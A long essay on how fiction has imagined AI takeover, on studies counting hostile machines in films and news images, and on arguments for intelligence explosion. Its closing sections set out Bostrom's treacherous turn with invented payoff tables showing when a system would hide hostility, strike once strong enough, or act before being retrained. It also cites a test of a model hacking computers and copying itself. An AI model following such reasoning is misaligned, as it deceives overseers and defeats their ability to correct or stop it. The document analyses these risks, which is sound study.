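The play has a change of motive, a desire to dominate and a quick, successful takeover, but no level of intelligence at which all this happens by itself. While the Robots surround the house, the characters argue about the cause, and Čapek doesn't settle the argument. Gall confesses that he secretly altered the Robots' "irritability" to make them more human. Helena had asked for the change, hoping that more human Robots would not hate people. Busman, who keeps the accounts, replies that Gall changed only a few hundred, about one in every million, and blames the sheer number of Robots. Alquist blames everyone who worked for profit or progress.

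The play is clearer about where the desire to dominate comes from. After the massacre, Alquist asks the Robots why they destroyed humanity. Radius answers, "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings. Read history." Pinker complains that writers of AI dystopias project human, and specifically male, ambition onto machines. Čapek made that connection on purpose. His Robots want to rule because they have become like people, so the complaint applies better to later writers who borrowed the revolt without the explanation.

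The lines above come from the 1923 English version, which is not a close translation. *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a web guide named after the play, notes that the translator, Paul Selver, combined two Robot characters into one and toned down the ending, so some of Radius's lines may belong to a different Robot in the Czech.

Others had imagined such a revolt before Čapek. In *The Wreck of the World*, an obscure novel of 1889, sentient machines rise against humanity. In Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master" (1899), a chess-playing automaton murders its inventor for beating it. Franklin counts Bierce's story among the forerunners of the fictional computer.

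### Brains that wake up

American pulp magazines published stories about mechanical brains that rebelled. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* recounts the plot of Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), in which a scientist builds a metal brain and makes it conscious by passing "T-waves" through it. While the scientist is away, the brain builds metal giants three hundred feet tall to conquer the world. They go on a rampage that stops only when the brain is destroyed. SF Encyclopedia's *Computers* observes that artificial brains in the early pulps tended to go mad and turn on their creators.

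The plot was already stale enough to joke about by March 1946, only a month after the US Army unveiled ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. That month Murray Leinster published "A Logic Named Joe", about a home computer that becomes independent and tries to be helpful, causing chaos by answering whatever people ask. Franklin quotes the narrator's assurance that Joe isn't like "these ambitious robots you read about", which decide that humans are inefficient and wipe them out.

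Hamilton's scientist deliberately makes the brain conscious. The idea that a mind might appear unplanned became prominent after the war, when real computers filled whole rooms and writers imagined much larger ones. According to SF Encyclopedia's *AI*, early science fiction tended to assume that intelligence would follow naturally once engineers had worked out how to build the machine. A writer who believed this could easily imagine a computer becoming conscious just because it had grown large enough or been connected to enough others.

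Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954) depicts a machine's sudden turn on humanity in about a page. Engineers link the computers of ninety-six billion planets and ask the combined machine whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," it replies. One of the engineers leaps for the switch, and a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. *The computer in science fiction* describes this as probably the first appearance of a joke that films like *Colossus* extend to two hours. In Brown's version, the machine crosses a threshold and wins instantly, but the story doesn't reveal what it wants beyond staying on.

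Arthur C. Clarke used the telephone system in "Dial F for Frankenstein", which appeared in Playboy in January 1964 according to SF Encyclopedia, or January 1965 according to SFADB, an index of science fiction. In the story, satellites link the world's telephone exchanges until the switches work like the neurons of a brain. One day in 1975 every phone rings at once, which the characters interpret as the cry of something newly born. The network begins to interfere with military systems. The engineers decide to shut down the satellites, but these no longer respond.

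Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) has the most explicit threshold for a computer becoming conscious. The authorities who run a lunar colony keep adding hardware to their central computer so that it can do more jobs. By its third year it has about one and a half times as many switching elements as a human brain has neurons, and it wakes up. The computer, Mike, is lonely, likes jokes and befriends a technician. It then helps the colonists win their independence, partly by hurling rocks at Earth, but it doesn't want to rule anyone.

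The computer in Heinlein's novel awakens after passing the same sort of threshold as Brown's and Clarke's, but the people nearest to it fare much better. Sudden awakening was a popular device by the mid-1960s, though writers had not yet agreed on what an awakened machine would want.

### Hatred and kindness

Harlan Ellison gave the most extreme answer in "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967). American, Russian and Chinese supercomputers, built to fight a world war, merge into a single conscious machine called AM. It kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. AM hates humans because they gave it a mind but no way to use its creativity, and it can't leave or die. Even here, intelligence alone doesn't explain the hatred, since a cleverer machine with more freedom might have had no grievance.

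Jack Williamson had already written the opposite kind of story, which many readers find just as frightening. The robots of "With Folded Hands" (1947) follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Almost anything people do could injure them, so the robots let them do almost nothing. They treat unhappiness as a medical problem and cure it with drugs or brain surgery, then carry their service to other planets. The robots never malfunction, acquire a new goal or come to dislike anyone, and their inventor gave them the directive with the best intentions.

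D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the source of the film, gives a guardian like Williamson's control of nuclear missiles. The computer justifies its rule by its duty to prevent war. The SF Encyclopedia nonetheless lists it among huge computers with "delusions of grandeur", so the disagreement about the film's Colossus extends to the book.

### Asimov's objection

Isaac Asimov thought the robot revolt was a bad plot and a bad prediction, and he called the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex". In the introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he recalled growing tired, as a young reader in the 1930s, of stories in which robots destroy their builders. He noted that toolmakers put hilts on knives and electricians insulate wires, and he saw no reason why people clever enough to build a robot would leave out the safeguards.

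The safeguards in Asimov's stories are the Three Laws of Robotics, which Franklin dates to a 1942 story. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the other two.

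That story, "Runaround", shows how Asimov used them. Two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium but give the order casually. Because the robot is expensive, its manufacturer has strengthened its Third Law. There is danger near the selenium pool, so the robot advances until the urge to protect itself balances the weak order, and then it circles the pool for hours. One of the men breaks the deadlock by walking into danger himself, which brings the First Law into play. Asimov's robots often malfunction because their rules interact in ways their makers hadn't foreseen, rather than out of ambition.

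Yet the Laws do not keep humans in charge. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that manage the world economy quietly push their opponents out of positions of influence, reasoning that humanity would suffer if anyone damaged the machines. Asimov presents this as a good outcome. SF Encyclopedia describes him as consistently favourable to a machine-run society, and cites a satirical 1975 story that questions whether people should want to rebel against one. Asimov rejected the malice and the violent revolt but kept the takeover, in a form similar to the one Butler's "Cellarius" had described. John W. Campbell, the magazine editor who helped Asimov formulate the Laws, had been less comfortable with the idea. In Campbell's story "The Machine" (1935), a benevolent machine leaves humanity because people are stagnating under its care.

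Franklin reports that the Polish writer Stanisław Lem made a complaint similar to Asimov's in a 1969 essay, attacking the simplistic treatment of thinking machines in most science fiction, especially Anglo-American science fiction.

### What scientists read, and what they gave back

Alan Turing's use of Butler's *Erewhon* is the best-documented case of a computer scientist drawing on this fiction, and one of the earliest. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk on a BBC radio programme, Turing said he expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He therefore thought that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as Butler had described in *Erewhon*. Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think had already listed the book's chapters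 on machines in its bibliography.

In a 1960 article in the journal Science, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, illustrated the danger of automation with two older stories, neither of which involves a rebellion. One was Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice. The other was "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. Wiener warned that a machine might grant a request just as literally, and too fast for anyone to intervene.

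I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, published the intelligence-explosion argument in 1965. Good observed that people seldom made the point about controlling a superintelligent machine outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." At least part of his argument had already appeared in science fiction. The machine in Campbell's 1935 story descends from thinking machines whose makers had them design better ones.

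Computer scientists soon influenced fiction in turn. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, as did Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Clarke's novel credits the two men with a discovery, in a fictional 1980s, that let engineers grow brains like HAL's. Kubrick defended HAL's breakdown by citing what most advanced computer theorists supposedly believed about machines and emotion. So people who later worried that their ideas about AI came from *2001* had partly got them from AI researchers, through a film-maker who chose the researchers' most dramatic opinions.

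Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and also wrote science fiction. His novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) begins with researchers accidentally reviving a malevolent superintelligence, which then conquers civilisations. The next year, Vinge presented an essay on "the coming technological singularity" at a NASA-sponsored symposium, predicting that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. The essay cites Good and lists several possible routes to superhuman intelligence. One is that large computer networks might "wake up", which is roughly the plot of "Dial F for Frankenstein".

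Some of fiction's influence on computer science had nothing to do with machine takeovers. Tim Berners-Lee has named Clarke's telephone story among the inspirations for the World Wide Web, apparently taking from it the idea of the network and not the threat. SF Encyclopedia credits William Gibson's novels with influencing the people who design computer interfaces.

### Whether the worry comes from science fiction

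Critics sometimes dismiss concern about AI takeover as an idea taken from science fiction. The dates below give this some support. They show when several of the main ideas appeared in fiction and in the work of the scientists above. The examples are early but not necessarily the earliest.

| Idea | In fiction or satire | In scientists' writing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines gradually supplant people | Butler, 1863 | Turing, 1951, citing Butler |
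| Created workers want to rule | Čapek, 1920 | None of these scientists relies on it |
| Thinking machines design better ones | Campbell, 1935 | Good, 1965 |
| A machine does harm by following its instructions | Williamson, 1947; older tales of wishes | Wiener, 1960, citing such tales |
| A network wakes up | Brown, 1954 | Vinge, 1993 |

Fiction came first in every row of the table, but dates can only rule out influence, not establish it. "Answer" cannot have influenced Turing's talk, because Brown published it three years later. Campbell's story could have influenced Good, who clearly knew some science fiction, but Good had also talked with Turing during the war, and either source would explain the 1965 paper. The evidence is much stronger where a scientist names the story, as Turing and Wiener did.

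The scientists also borrowed selectively. Turing took the prospect of machines in control from Butler, whose machines have no ambition. Wiener took the idea of a wish that is granted too literally. Turing, Wiener and Good all make their arguments without the machine that wakes up wanting to be master, the part of the tradition that critics find silliest. That machine had been available since 1920 and was a joke by 1946. Vinge comes closest to the films, but he bases his essay's case on trends in computing, not on the villain of the novel. Butler started from Darwin, so even the oldest item in the table began as a response to science.

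The worry could still be correct even if it came entirely from novels. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. The physicist Leo Szilard read the book in 1932 and the following year conceived of the nuclear chain reaction that made such weapons possible. Wells got the details wrong, since his bombs go on exploding for days, and most other weapons in early science fiction never worked. Szilard and others had to work out the physics to tell the real danger from the imaginary ones, because all of them had appeared in fiction.

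The origin of a belief matters when someone cites the fact that people hold it as evidence that it is true. Agreement among experts who fear a machine takeover is stronger evidence if they reached that view separately than if they all absorbed it from the same few films as teenagers. Novelists also choose futures that make good plots, a tendency that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "good-story bias", so the popularity of a scenario in fiction tells us little about its probability. Neither point affects an argument whose steps people can check. For example, whether real machines can pool what they learn, as Turing claimed, doesn't depend on what he had read.

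## How often fiction and news images show machines turning on people

The works described so far can't show how common machine rebellions are, because they are famous and people often cite them for containing one. Measuring this requires choosing a sample by some rule and coding every work in it the same way. Several researchers and hobbyists have done so and found that hostile machines are common but far from universal. None of these counts covers the full takeover storyline.

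### Friends and foes

*How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, a 2025 article in the newsletter Stat Significant, is the largest count of films. It used a model trained to identify AI characters in more than 24,000 film summaries from Wikipedia and classify them as friend or foe. AI characters became more common in the 1980s and again from the 2010s, and now appear in nearly 15% of mainstream films. About half are villains, a share that has stayed the same for seventy years.

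If both figures hold for this decade, around 7% of mainstream films have a machine villain. Someone who watches fifty films a year would see three or four such films. Audiences see more hostile machines than they used to, but only because they see more fictional machines of every kind.

The article interprets the result as a roughly 50% chance that AI "will seek our annihilation", which goes well beyond what the model measured. A machine villain may only be working for a human criminal or guarding a secret. HAL is a foe on any reasonable reading, but it doesn't want to rule or exterminate humanity. The article also gives no error rate for the model, and films such as *Terminator 2*, which has one heroic machine and one murderous one, don't fit a choice between friend and foe.

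Smaller studies also find a mixture. In 34 popular films and franchises about social robots, Oliveira and Yadollahi found that film-makers tend to make robots either extremely sociable or violent, with the sociable ones slightly more common. Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021), in *Does cinema form the future of robotics?*, classified 108 robots from 134 popular films by job. Some 47% were servants or soldiers, and 15% started as servants but left their assigned task during the story. Neither figure measures rebellion. The T-1000 in *Terminator 2* tries to kill a boy but counts as a soldier because it is following orders, and the robots that leave their tasks include the harmless Andrew in *Bicentennial Man*.

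Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and grouped their themes into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity. They hope for a life free of work but fear becoming redundant. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will stop needing one another. The last pair is the hope that AI will give its owners power over others and the fear that it will turn against them. Takeover stories express this last fear, which Cave and Dihal call "uprising". *Colossus* contains both the hope and the fear, since two governments build machines to gain an advantage over each other and lose control of both. The four pairs classify themes but don't show how many of the 300 works contain an uprising.

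### Counting the parts of the plot

The closest thing to a count of this storyline is *Untold AI* (2018), a series of blog posts by Christopher Noessel, who writes about technology in science fiction. Noessel started with films and television shows listed by a workshop group, then added others from a Wikipedia list and the film database IMDb. For each of the 120 works, Noessel asked what a viewer could reasonably conclude about AI. The answers came to 35 messages, and one work could have several.

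The most common message was that AI will be a useful servant, followed by the message that evil people will use it for evil ends. The table shows where *Untold AI* ranks the messages closest to the storyline and those closest to researchers' arguments.

| Idea | Closest message | Rank out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI will evolve too quickly for people to manage | 9th |
| Change of motives | AI will spontaneously develop sentience or emotions | 10th |
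| Domination | AI will seek to subjugate us | 3rd |
| Successful takeover | None | – |
| Extermination | AI will seek to eliminate humans | 14th |
| Indifference | Humans will be immaterial to AI | 15th |
| Single-minded pursuit of a goal | AI will be an unreasonable optimiser | 23rd |
| Resistance to correction | AI will resist changes to its goals | 25th |
| Badly specified goals | AI will interpret instructions in surprising ways | 26th |

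On this count, domination by machines is one of the most common messages about AI on screen. The problems central to the research arguments, such as machines taking their instructions too literally, are much rarer.

The ranking also puts a rough limit on how common the full storyline can be, since the whole plot can be no more common than its rarest part. If spontaneous sentience is a fair stand-in for the change of motives, at least nine other messages are at least as common as the full storyline. Noessel shared the underlying spreadsheet, so somebody could count the works that combine an awakening, rapid growth and an attempt to subjugate people, though they would still have to check whether the takeover succeeds.

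Some of the villains are bad from the start, so they never turn on anyone. According to *Untold AI*, such villains were especially common between 1965 and 1985, and writers have since mostly replaced them with machines that have a reason for what they do. Noessel also scored the tone of each work from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average was slightly negative and had been improving unevenly since *Metropolis* in 1927.

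The coding depends on one person's judgement, and Noessel calls it "much more of a craft than a science". Long franchises such as *Terminator* count several times, while an entire television series may count once. Still, Noessel's count is better evidence than Scott and Yampolskiy's claim that most shows about AI failure follow the *Terminator* pattern, which they don't support with a count.

### When software does the reading

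Noessel's ranking conflicts with a larger study. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to list works in which a machine behaves well or badly, recall the important decisions, and label the reasons for the bad ones. The model produced 824 titles. Misread directives made up 14.8% of the reasons, utilitarian calculation (sacrificing some people for a greater good) 14.6%, and conflicting goals 11.9%. Self-preservation made up 5.1%, and emergent behaviour, the nearest label to an awakening, only 0.4%.

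These figures make fiction look much more like the research arguments than Noessel's do, partly because the studies counted different things. Noessel coded the message of a whole story, which may not change because a computer misreads one order in one scene. The list of 824 titles also includes 95 non-fiction books, among them Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one of the best-known sources of those arguments.

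A more serious problem is that the model worked from memory, without the scripts or books. Sermanet and colleagues give an example in which the model described Skynet as launching its missiles as a logical step to preserve the planet. In the film, Skynet saw people as a threat to itself. The mistake makes Skynet resemble Colossus. If the model made similar mistakes with less famous works, it would have overcounted utilitarian machines and undercounted frightened ones.

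The researchers also showed people 51 of the dilemmas and asked which decisions they would want a machine to make. The fictional machines' own choices matched people's preferences only 21.2% of the time. This figure covers only moments the model picked out as ethical tests, so robots that do harmless chores for a whole film would hardly be represented.

In *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) used software that groups passages by vocabulary to analyse the synopses of 113 films. The largest group, which they named "antagonist", made up 27% of the passages the software could classify. Another, "support", made up 22%. These are shares of text, so they don't show how many of the films have an AI antagonist.

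The antagonist group consists mainly of the *Terminator* films, and its vocabulary includes "gun", "truck", "shoot" and "door". *Colossus* and *2001* are in a different group, "institution", along with words such as "Soviet", "president" and "government", while *The Matrix* mostly falls under "rule". Colossus is the clearest example of a machine that takes over the world, but the software separated it from the antagonists because it gives orders instead of chasing people. Longer synopses wouldn't fix this. Someone has to work out what the machine wants, and as *Colossus* shows, people who have watched the whole film may still disagree.

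### Stories from other countries

Most of these samples lean heavily towards the United States. American companies made or helped to make 103 of Noessel's 120 works. India makes nearly three times as many films as the United States but contributed only four works, and Nigeria, another major producer, contributed none. Noessel concluded that film-makers in those countries are less interested in AI, but also warned that the sources are probably biased towards works in English. The sample could not include Indian films that English-speaking fans had never listed.

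*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) covers 115 fictional AIs, 55 from Japanese works and 52 from American ones. Most came from novels. The researchers selected them with critics and a writer from Japan's association of science fiction writers. They rated each AI from 0 to 1 on qualities such as friendliness, consciousness and ability to learn, then looked for groups of similar AIs.

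The machines fell into four types. Humanlike characters had an average friendliness of 0.84, and infrastructure, meaning networked systems that run buildings or societies, scored 0.82. Simple machines scored 0.58, and "buddies", such as intelligent vehicles that work alongside a person, scored 0.56. HAL is a buddy in this scheme and Skynet is infrastructure.

The infrastructure AIs had the broadest abilities and were the best learners, yet on average they were about as friendly as the humanlike characters. If fiction usually followed the takeover storyline, the most capable machines should have been the least friendly. The comparison is suggestive at most, because the experts chose works for their variety, influence and originality, so the averages don't describe a typical fictional AI. The differences in friendliness between the types were also not statistically significant.

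Osawa and colleagues compared types of machine rather than countries, so they did not test the common belief that Japanese writers portray robots more kindly than American writers do, although they had the material to do so. University of Tsukuba's *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction*, a 2026 research announcement, describes AIs that act as supporters, companions and sometimes equal partners across films, animation, literature and games, but it does not say how often each role appears. None of these studies counts Chinese fiction separately, so they cannot show whether stories of machines turning on people are more or less common there.

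### Robots in the news

Campaigners complain that news outlets illustrate almost any article about AI with a humanoid robot. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, said that when the institute first began to discuss the dangers of AI, a Terminator appeared in all the coverage of its work.

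In German news images about AI, by contrast, people appear more often than robots. Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, in *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, recorded every object in 818 images from 589 articles about AI in six national newspapers and magazines. They compared 2019 with the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People were the most common, at 44% of objects in the first period and 45% in the second, and were usually the scientists, managers or artists in the story. Robots fell from 16% to 7%, while computers rose from 9% to 13%.

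Only 8% of the later articles on generative AI carried a robot picture. The researchers suggest that journalists who had used ChatGPT began to think of AI as an ordinary computer program. Although the share of articles with robot pictures fell, the newspapers were publishing so much more about AI that the number of these pictures rose from about 35 to 67. Nearly all the robots in the later pictures were humanlike.

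The earlier studies that Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues summarise had mixed results. Zhai and colleagues used automated analysis to study news images from 2015 to 2019, and found that images of robots were the most common type and were becoming more common. Kong found people in 72% of news photographs in the New York Times and 85% of those in China Daily. Pictures that showed AI itself typically showed a humanoid robot. China Daily is an English-language state newspaper with many foreign readers, so its photographs are weak evidence of what most people in China see.

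None of these results contradicts Javorsky. An editor who illustrates an article about a new laboratory with a scientist's portrait might still choose a Terminator for one about human extinction. To check, someone would need to count the images in articles about AI risk separately and distinguish menacing robots from friendly ones. The German sample also leaves out tabloids, whose pictures may be more sensational.

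The coverage is less gloomy than the complaints might suggest. The most common framing in the German articles emphasised AI's opportunities, though that framing's share fell from 27% to 22%. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites an analysis of the New York Times that found consistently more optimism than pessimism about AI.

### Why writers choose a machine villain

Thrillers need an opponent, and a machine is a convenient one. Noessel compares AI villains to space aliens, because writers can make either purely evil without condemning any country or ideology, and audiences can hate them without guilt. Rebellious robots can also stand in for people. Osawa and colleagues interpret the workers in *R.U.R.* as a way of writing about slave labour and racial discrimination. If so, the story is about the revolt and has little to do with technology.

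A superintelligence is hard to write about because it could outthink the heroes at every step, leaving little plot. Noessel observes that writers get round this by making the machine less clever than its reputation, like Skynet, or so new that it still has weaknesses, like Colossus. A new machine is useful to a screenwriter because it is already dangerous but people still have a chance against it. Saffari and colleagues found few robots of limited intelligence in the films they studied, and suggest that interesting conflicts with people arise only when a robot can make its own decisions.

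An awakening also gives a machine a motive in seconds. In the 1984 comedy *Electric Dreams*, a computer comes to life after its owner spills champagne on it. Explaining how a badly chosen goal led to a disaster would take much longer, and the machine might not make much of a character. The Stat Significant article finds the Entity, the rogue program in *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, dull for a similar reason. It has a plan but no charisma, and the other characters spend much of the first hour discussing it to make it more concrete. A robot is easier to film, and robots appear in about three-quarters of Noessel's sample. Picture editors have the same difficulty because there is nothing to photograph inside a language model.

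These explanations come from critics and researchers, who inferred them from finished films without asking the writers. The 2004 film *I, Robot* allows a more direct comparison with Asimov's stories. VIKI, the film's central computer, means well, like the machines that run the economy in the stories, and wants to end human conflict. But the film adds an army of robots that tries to take over a city. Drama doesn't always need a hostile machine. The *Star Wars* films get their conflict mainly from wars between people, and their best-known robots are on the heroes' side.

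## Whether rising intelligence could bring a sudden change in behaviour

A sudden change in a machine could be a jump in its abilities, a new motive, or only a change in its behaviour. In the last case, a machine that had improved slowly for years might suddenly turn on people even though its goals had not changed.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The best-known argument for a jump in ability comes from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, including some more intelligent than itself. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build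 such a machine in the twentieth century.

Writers often quote Good's conclusion that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that they tend to drop the condition at the end of the sentence, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". So Good didn't assume that an explosion in ability would determine the machine's goals.

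The idea was several years old by then. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, dates Good's first version to 1959. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, but one with the intelligence of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. In this account, most of the work comes before the machine reaches the human range, and it crosses that range quickly. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

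The 1962 essay also contains the premise of D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, published four years later. Good wrote that if America and Russia build the first two machines, the machines will presumably decide to connect themselves into one. He presented this cheerfully, as a possible route to world government.

Good's steps show that machines could improve machines, but not how fast. That depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose a machine takes a year to double its ability, which also doubles the speed of its research. If the next doubling takes the same amount of work, it needs six months, the one after that needs three, and in theory any number of doublings fit into two years. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, each takes a year, and ability grows steadily without an explosion. If each takes four times as much work as the one before,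 the second needs two years and the third needs four.

### Reasons to expect slower growth

Good considered whether machine intelligence has a ceiling, and thought it "odds on" that it doesn't. In a note in the 1962 essay, the editor raised a different difficulty, that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. The editor's example, psychical research, is dated, but the point doesn't depend on it.

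Besides thinking, research also involves building computers, running experiments and checking results. Imagine a project that takes 100 days, half of them spent thinking and half waiting for experiments to finish. If a machine thinks ten times faster, the project takes 55 days. If it thinks infinitely fast, the project still takes 50. A clever enough machine might lower that limit by finding ways to do fewer or shorter experiments, but until it does, further increases in intelligence save less and less time.

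Another reason to doubt a single threshold, given by Bengio, is that AI systems have uneven abilities. In December 2025, he told Stone that they planned "at the level of a child", though they were improving rapidly, while the best models already outperformed people at some mathematics and coding. If a machine is far ahead of people in one skill and behind them in another, it is unclear when it would count as having overtaken them.

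But uneven abilities can also produce sudden jumps in performance. A long task fails if any step in it fails. A system that gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time finishes the whole task only 11% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 60% of the time, and at 99%, 90%. A modest improvement at each step can therefore turn a task the system nearly always fails into one it nearly always completes. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test of whether a model could break into computers and copy itself. The model found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited those about 53% of the time, and then copied itself 88% of the time with the help of some ready-made tools. Together these rates give an overall success rate of about 37%. Exploiting weaknesses was the least reliable step, so progress on that skill alone could make the whole attack much more reliable.

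Superintelligence might arrive without any single machine being cleverer than a person. Google DeepMind's 2026 report defines it as roughly the ability to do what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten years, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026). The report's projection starts with 1,000 copies of a human-level system and grows tenfold each year, reaching 100 million after five years. If the copies shared what they learned and thought faster than people, they would be superintelligent as a group. This growth would be fast, but no individual copy would have crossed a threshold. The report also lists six obstacles, and i-SCOOP's *From AGI to ASI* notes that the report treats machines improving machines as one pathway among several.

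### What the AI companies reported in 2026

AI now does much of the work of building AI, so researchers can look for signs that an intelligence explosion is beginning. The evidence from the leading companies is mixed.

Anthropic says its model Claude writes most of the company's code, but reports of the figure range from 80% in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* to over 90% in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Writing code is only part of research, and Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement by comparing its choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, but two measurements can't show whether the rise is speeding up.

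METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, has a longer series of measurements. The length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete alone used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four, so its yearly growth has risen from a little over threefold to about eightfold. The faster pace fits Good's argument, though larger budgets could also produce it. Even smooth growth at this pace can take people by surprise. If AI can do an hour's work one December and a full working day's the next, someone who tried it only on those two occasions would think its ability had jumped.

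In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but it also found that AI was automating some components of the research while humans remained involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

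Both statements may be true, though they seem contradictory. In the article, recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors, whereas Good's machine would do everything itself. Such help could matter a great deal to the scientists even if the whole process still had to wait for experiments, as in the 100-day project.

Experts also disagree about what the trend means. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes some observers who expect fully automated research and rapid acceleration, and others who see a mundane extension of existing tools. Some investors are betting on rapid acceleration. Recursive Superintelligence, a company founded to build self-improving AI, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history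 is here* (2026).

The 2026 findings are therefore good evidence of rapid growth and of machines contributing to it, but they are not evidence that growth has become an explosion. The word "sudden" also covers a wide range in this debate, since Eden found some accounts in which the turning point lasts a few hours and others in which it lasts decades.

### The treacherous turn

A machine's behaviour could change suddenly even if its ability grew slowly. Nick Bostrom argued this in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called the change a treacherous turn. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a philosophical commentary on the book, presents the argument as his answer to an obvious criticism of the case for doom. The criticism is that people could test an AI while it was still weak and release it only if it behaved well.

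The excerpt published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* describes a scenario in which such testing could mislead everyone. Driverless vehicles and military drones have a few fatal accidents, which investigators trace to poor judgement by the machines. Engineers make the machines smarter, and accidents fall. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI, and years of data support this conclusion. Researchers then develop a much more general system, which behaves better and better in a closed test environment as they increase its intelligence. They release it, and it attacks once it is strong enough to win.

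A calculation with invented numbers shows how a gradual rise in ability could lead to a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose a system values continued cooperation at 40, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. If its chance of success is 10%, an attempt is worth 10 on average, so it cooperates. Once the chance passes 40%, an attempt is worth more than cooperation. If the chance rises smoothly from 10% to 50% as the system improves, the developers see good behaviour until it passes 40% and then an attack, even though the system values each outcome the same throughout.

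*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, explains the same change in terms of trade. A weak agent gets more of what it wants by coordinating and trading with others, but once it is strong, it may be able to take what it wants and resist attempts to switch it off.

The 40% threshold comes entirely from the payoffs, and other payoffs move it a long way:

| Situation | Value of cooperating | Value of a failed attempt | The system acts above |
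|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| Cooperation suits it very well | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| It expects people to replace it soon | 5 | 0 | 5% |
| Failure would be a disaster for it | 40 | −100 | 70% |

A system that expects people to replace it soon has little to lose, so it acts against them while it is still weak and will probably fail. The dangerous cases are those in which cooperation is worth continuing for years but not forever.

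Bostrom also describes a version in which the AI never pretends. Its final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and at first it can only do this by giving helpful answers, being pleasant and earning money. Then it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Its goal has not changed, and its earlier good behaviour was sincere in the sense that it was then the best way to reach that goal.

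The closest film match to Bostrom's argument is Skynet in *Terminator 3*, which hides its hostility until the military gives it control of the weapons. But most film machines that turn on people do so because something has happened to their minds, whereas the machine in Bostrom's argument turns without any such change.

### Whether a real system would wait

An AI system would have reason to wait until it was strong enough to take power only if it had a goal that outlasted its current task. Taking power later would not help a chatbot whose only goal was to answer the current question well. The goal would also have to survive retraining, because otherwise the version that became strong enough to act would no longer have it.

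Bostrom suggests that an AI might accept being switched off if it expected its makers to give the next system a similar goal. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examined it would trust their next design more.

Retraining also affects how long a system would wait. Suppose an attempt now has a 50% chance of success, and the system expects that chance to reach 90% later. If there is a 30% risk that people will change its goal in the meantime, which it counts as failure, waiting gives it a 63% chance overall, so it waits. If the risk is 50%, waiting gives it only a 45% chance, so it acts now. Frequent retraining would therefore make such systems more likely to act early, when people would have a better chance of stopping them.

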